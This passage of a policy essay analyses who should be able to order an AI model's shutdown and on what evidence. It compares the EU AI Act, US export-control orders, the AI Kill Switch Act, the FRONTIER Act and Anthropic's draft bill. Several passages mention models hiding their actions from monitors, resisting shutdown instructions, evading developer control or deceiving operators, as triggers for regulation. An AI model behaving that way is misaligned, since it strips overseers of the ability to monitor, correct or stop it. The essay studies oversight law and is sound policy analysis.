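Manual fallbacks need people, and people lose skills they don't use, although the evidence from colonoscopy is mixed. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Price (2026) worries in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* that training will stop once people expect AI to take over. A reserve of trained workers would help, but its members would have to practise regularly, and somebody would have to pay them for work a machine does more cheaply.

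A hospital group has a fairly weak financial reason to pay for a fallback on its own. Suppose a fallback costs $3 million a year and the chance of a sudden withdrawal is 5% a year. Without the fallback, a withdrawal would cost the group $20 million and do another $60 million of harm to patients and neighbouring hospitals. The group's own expected loss is $1 million a year, which is less than the fallback costs. The expected loss to everyone, including the group, is $4 million a year, so the fallback is worth buying.

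Companies also seem to be adopting AI faster than they learn to manage it. In a Deloitte survey cited by RAND, only one in five firms already using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. So regulators will probably have to require fallbacks for the most essential functions, as they require banks to write resolution plans, or else pay for some of the fallbacks. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, also recommends making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy, though it focuses mainly on attacks on industrial equipment.

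The same rule would not suit every operator. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* points out that American infrastructure operators include water authorities run by one person, who can hardly maintain a second AI model and hold quarterly drills. Many American water utilities already belong to mutual-aid networks that lend staff and equipment after storms, and those networks could also lend people who know how to run a plant by hand. A very small utility might be better off keeping its old control software and using the AI only for advice, so that the pumps keep running if the model is withdrawn.

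## Who should be able to order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A hospital with a fallback can keep running when a model is withdrawn, but somebody still has to order the withdrawal. The developer can usually do so on its own authority. If it refuses, because it doubts the danger or would lose too much money, a government needs some power to compel it. Lawmakers have to decide who holds that power and how sure the holder must be before using it.

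### Powers that governments already have

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission normally has to give the provider at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

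That test is loose, so the Commission could act on fairly early evidence. But its power stops at the EU's borders, and the fine may not be enough to make a developer comply. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would risk a fine of $1.5 billion, which could be less than it earns from a popular model in Europe.

American officials have fewer written powers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release, but expressly creates no licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary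 when a developer that declines to take part could face a sudden export control. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

Licensing systems normally have published criteria. As of late June, the government had not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, and The Information reported in early November that the government was still refusing to release information about the framework. Congress has also exempted decisions under the export-control law from most ordinary judicial review. This lets the government act quickly, but a developer can't tell what evidence would justify an order or what would end one.

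HSF Kramer suggests that companies in Anthropic's position may do better by negotiating than by suing. That is probably good advice for one company, but if they all follow it, their disputes won't lead to a court ruling on whether the power exists. A customer's lawsuit might lead to a ruling first. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government in June over its loss of access.

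### Three ways to write a shutdown power

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) describes it as a response to hacks by rogue models. The bill would let the Homeland Security secretary, acting through the director of CISA, order a company to stop a model after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful instruction to shut down, and a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

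Officials therefore wouldn't have to predict a disaster. But the incident must have happened outside structured testing, so a model deceiving its monitors in a laboratory would not count. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail and the company could go to the federal appeals court in Washington.

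The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several listed things, such as help someone build a weapon or evade its developer's control. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and applies the word to the risk, so officials could presumably act on a danger that exists today even if the disaster might be months away.

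The secretary could first issue a provisional order, which would take effect as soon as the developer receives it and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem before that, but not if the danger is too urgent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days. The secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at the time. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

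Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to petition a federal court before suspending a model. The department would have to prove a foreseeable and imminent risk, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

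In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had called for regulations that would give governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments and be designed to prevent overreach. The draft creates that authority, but most of its detail is about preventing overreach.

In the invented hospital case, the fact that the model hid its actions would be enough for an order under the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to explain how the deception creates a material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, but could suspend the model while working that out. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would have to persuade a judge while the model kept running.

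| Rule | Who decides | Proof required | Speed | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Usually at least ten working days; faster if urgent | EU courts | None |
| US voluntary review backed by export controls (in practice) | Commerce Department and the White House | No published standard | 90 minutes in June 2026 | Limited and largely untested | None |
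| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Homeland Security secretary, through CISA | A covered incident has occurred | As soon as practicable after the order | Secretary within five days of a request, then an appeals court | No clause |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary view is enough at first | From delivery of the order | Hearing decided within 30 days; court after a final order | No clause |
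| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | After the court rules | Built in, since a judge decides first | None reported |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer, under its own safety plan | Conditions the developer sets in advance | "Promptly" | Attorney general could sue | None |

Some dangerous models would fall outside these rules. The FRONTIER Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could raise but not lower. That is an odd choice, because better methods may let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. In the framework behind its draft, Anthropic (2026) sets an initial threshold of 10²⁵ operations and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense. The AI Kill Switch Act also has a revenue test, so a small company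 with a dangerous model could escape it, though officials would update the definitions every year.

Congress would also have to reconcile the bills. The FRONTIER Act would bar any federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, except under the act itself or another law that expressly refers to it. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference, so if Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that many of CISA's shutdown orders were unenforceable.

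The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would set the limits much earlier. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A general ban like this reduces the need to prove that a particular model is about to cause a disaster, because the main question becomes whether the model has a banned trait. The ban would also work poorly for a model that thousands of hospitals already use, unless they had time and money to replace it.

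A Senate bill that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were preparing may matter more. Semafor described it as the only proposal with a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. If the final text is that narrow, it might not cover a model that deceives its operators without helping anyone build a weapon.

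### What the rules do about disruption

The proposals also differ on how much officials should worry about the harm from the shutdown itself. Critical infrastructure status could have its most direct legal effect here.

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly. Its final text also required developers carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement was mild, since a developer could consider that risk and still shut the model down.

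SB 1047 also would have covered more of the supply chain than later state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill would have put obligations on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while California's later law, SB 53, covers only developers. Computing providers matter for a shutdown because they may be running the copies of the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings.

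The AI Kill Switch Act includes measures to prepare for disruption from a shutdown, including provisions on backup systems. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a company that receives an order must also tell affected users, as far as practicable. The bill makes shutdown easier in one respect when a model works in critical infrastructure. It lists disobeying instructions there as an example of a model pursuing an unintended goal, which counts as a covered incident.

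The FRONTIER Act's emergency section does not mention disruption, but it lets the commerce secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels and set a timetable. The secretary could, for example, stop a model from acting as an agent but let it keep drafting hospital notes for another week. An emergency order would also cover modified versions of the same model unless it exempted them, so a hospital whose fallback is a retrained copy of the suspended model could lose both on the same day.

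Anthropic's draft, by contrast, would require the judge to consider the harm that blocking a model would cause to the developer, users and the public, according to Hashim. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on. The omission may matter less than it seems, because officials would already have had to prove a catastrophic risk. But the more people depended on a model, the stronger the developer's case against an order would be. If the government had designated the model as critical infrastructure, the developer could cite that as official confirmation that losing it would be debilitating.

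A critical infrastructure designation could weigh against a shutdown in court even if it creates no duty to keep a model running. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the part it called "not precise enough," but that part concerned state laws.

State "right to compute" laws create a different obstacle. Montana's 2025 law requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, which is close to the strictest test American courts apply. A state agency that ordered a data centre to stop running a model might have to show that no milder step would work.

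The same law requires whoever deploys a critical AI system that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy. One of the law's examples of a compelling interest is ensuring that such policies exist. An earlier version of the bill would have required more, including a way to disable the AI and return the facility to human control. A policy that follows a recognised standard might well include such a switch, but the final law does not explicitly require one.

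Montana's law is probably a small obstacle to a shutdown in practice. It restricts government, so a developer or power company can still switch off its own system. As a state law, it cannot block a valid federal order. Preventing mass deaths is surely a compelling interest, although a court might spend weeks deciding whether a full shutdown was narrowly tailored to it. A legislature copying the law could avoid that delay by exempting temporary safety orders.

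### How sure do officials need to be?

A short suspension should need less proof than a permanent removal. Suppose officials suspect that a model is dangerous, and a court would need two weeks to decide. Under the invented figures used earlier, a dangerous model has a 0.5% chance each day of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. If the officials are right, leaving the model on for those two weeks would carry an expected loss of about $68 billion.

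If the officials suspend the model first, customers lose two weeks of service. Suppose this costs $5 billion when customers have fallbacks. Suspending first is then worthwhile if the suspicion has more than about a 7% chance of being right. If customers have no fallbacks and the cost is $50 billion, the chance must be above about 74%. A country that has prepared fallbacks can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

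If officials suspended every model they thought had a 7% chance of being dangerous, they would be wrong about 13 times in 14. Each suspension might be sensible, but developers would be furious and the public would soon stop believing the warnings. Officials would therefore need to keep early suspensions short and use the mildest step that removes most of the danger.

The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this approach. At the first hearing, the commerce secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. American nuclear rules use the same phrase for orders that take effect immediately, and contrast it with "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". A judge reviewing a final order would ask only whether it was arbitrary or unlawful, which leaves the secretary considerable discretion. Anthropic's draft would instead have the judge weigh the evidence afresh.

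More deference from courts helps when the danger is real but hard to measure. A law could also state what officials must show when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, to avoid a court defeat like the one over MetLife.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose serious threats such as large cyberattacks or loss of control. Each claim in it would rest on evidence, such as a test in which the model failed to help an amateur break into a computer. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, and a government agency could then coordinate emergency containment.

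Under Ortega's trigger, officials would ask whether the developer's argument for safety still holds, which is easier to answer than whether a disaster is coming. Nuclear regulators reasoned similarly when they shut five reactors in 1979. But almost any surprising result weakens some claim in a safety argument, so the trigger suits reports and brief restrictions better than long shutdowns.

Officials also need the evidence in time to act on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident. Over that period, a model with a 0.5% daily risk of causing the disaster has about a 7% chance of doing so. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the independent auditors in the FRONTIER Act would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary. Ortega's 24-hour limit looks better for a model that may be deceiving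 its operators, even if the first report contains little more than a warning.

### How a shutdown power could go wrong

Anthropic has good reason to fear a government that can switch off its models, because a district court found in August that officials had punished the company for criticising them. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks this experience has left Anthropic more worried about rules aimed at itself than about weak rules for everyone. Anthropic's draft could be self-interested and still address a real danger.

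The FRONTIER Act has several protections against an abusive order. The secretary would have to describe the danger, state what would end the suspension and give the developer all the information behind the order at a hearing. Congress would get a copy within three days. Anthropic's customers had much less information during the June withdrawal.

But under the bill, a secretary could use a provisional order to suspend a disfavoured company's new model for 45 days, let the order lapse and perhaps never have to defend it before a judge. Only final orders would have to be public. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one existed, except for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's position or authority under it, is unconstitutional. A claim that one particular order was retaliation does not clearly fit that exception. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the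 same facts, but a single 45-day suspension could be enough to ruin a launch.

The power would also affect companies that never receive an order. A developer that knows officials can stop its product may agree to unrelated demands, such as dropping limits on military use. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI, accept that their measures would significantly expand governmental authority. They argue that waiting could make things worse, because controlling dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. This is a good argument for granting narrow powers now, but officials can also use it to justify almost any power.

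Whoever can order a shutdown may have conflicting duties. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, CISA would order shutdowns, and one designation proposal would have it lead the AI sector and protect it from disruption. CISA would know which hospitals needed help, but it might hesitate to stop systems it had spent years protecting. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because it promotes American technology abroad.

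Another worry is that careless shutdowns will drive customers to foreign models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised "borderless access". They treat the launch as a response to the order. The advertising may have been, but a leading model takes much longer than a day to train. They also report that Chinese models with downloadable weights rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. Much of that growth presumably came before June.

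Their underlying argument still matters for safety. A customer who downloads a model to avoid American orders can keep running it whatever the developer or the US government decides. Using a shutdown power badly could therefore leave more people relying on models that nobody can withdraw.

Graylin and Rosenwasser oppose controls on foreign access but support regulation at home. They note that China requires a security assessment before a public AI service launches, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. China's regulator can also suspend providers. These rules make it harder to argue that a country with a shutdown power must fall behind China, though a government that used its power often or unpredictably could still lose customers and investment.

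A shutdown could also remove a country's cyber defences. Anthropic had been letting selected security companies, technology firms and the US government use Mythos to find software flaws before attackers did. The June order led it to withdraw Mythos 5 from everyone, and it was two weeks before the government let a limited group of vetted users back. An attacker using a different model would not have been interrupted. The FRONTIER Act would let officials exempt defenders from an order. That would help if the worry was misuse by criminals, but not if the model was deceiving its operators, because such a model should not be guarding a power company's network.

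### Drafting a designation that leaves room for a shutdown

If a government designates AI as critical infrastructure, most of the legal danger depends on a few drafting choices. Some of these choices appear in current bills, and others are inferred from industries that already have continuity duties.

| Choice | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attach continuity duties to the essential function, not the model | Inferred from gas pipeline law, British impact tolerances and the rule on retiring E-3 aircraft |
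| Exempt safety shutdowns from those duties | Inferred from nuclear licences and the Dodd-Frank rule for urgent changes to payment systems |
| Protect developers that shut down in good faith | Inferred from the Defense Production Act; the FRONTIER Act proposes immunity for auditors |
| Make emergency orders expire | Proposed in the FRONTIER Act for orders that stop a model; inferred from the Campbell coal plant for orders that keep one running |
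| Act first and review quickly | Proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act; nuclear regulators already do it |

Tying the duty to the function takes little more than a sentence saying that no operator has to use a particular model. The exemption for safety shutdowns is harder to draft, because a developer could retire an unprofitable model, call the retirement a safety measure, and escape its duty to customers. Payment systems that make an urgent change must tell their supervisor within 24 hours, and the law could require AI developers to do the same, with a short account of the evidence. A developer that made up the danger would lose the exemption and face a penalty.

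Liability protection should cover claims that arise from the shutdown, such as a customer's demand for damages because the service stopped, but not harm the model had already done. Otherwise a developer could use a shutdown to escape responsibility for that harm. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over catastrophic risks but contains no comparable protection for a developer that voluntarily stops a model. Protecting the developer would be more useful to an engineer who has to decide quickly whether to withdraw a model.

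Neither House bill compensates anyone. Paying the developer would reduce its resistance to a shutdown, but would also reward a company for building something dangerous. Paying hospitals and other essential users for the emergency cost of switching makes more sense, particularly if they had practised using their fallbacks. The government could recover the money from developers later, as it did when it charged other banks for the cost of protecting Silicon Valley Bank's depositors.

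Orders to keep a model running and orders to stop one should expire differently. Letting the first kind lapse is a fairly safe default, because the developer is then free to stop the model. But when an order to stop a dangerous model lapses, the danger may return on a date chosen before investigators knew what was wrong. The FRONTIER Act handles this reasonably well, because the secretary can keep renewing the suspension on current evidence, though a missed deadline would still free the developer to restart the model. A better default would let the model return only in stages.

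Suspending a model before a hearing is easier to defend if a judge reviews the case soon afterwards. The FRONTIER Act delays court review for too long, and Anthropic's draft leaves the model running while the courts decide. A law could combine the two by letting the secretary suspend a model immediately and requiring a court to examine the evidence within, say, seven days, without deference to the government. Dodd-Frank gives a court only 24 hours when a financial company contests its seizure, so a week should be possible. At the invented daily risk of 0.5%, suspending the model for that week would avoid about a 3% chance of disaster, and a company that officials had targeted unfairly would lose seven days instead of 45.
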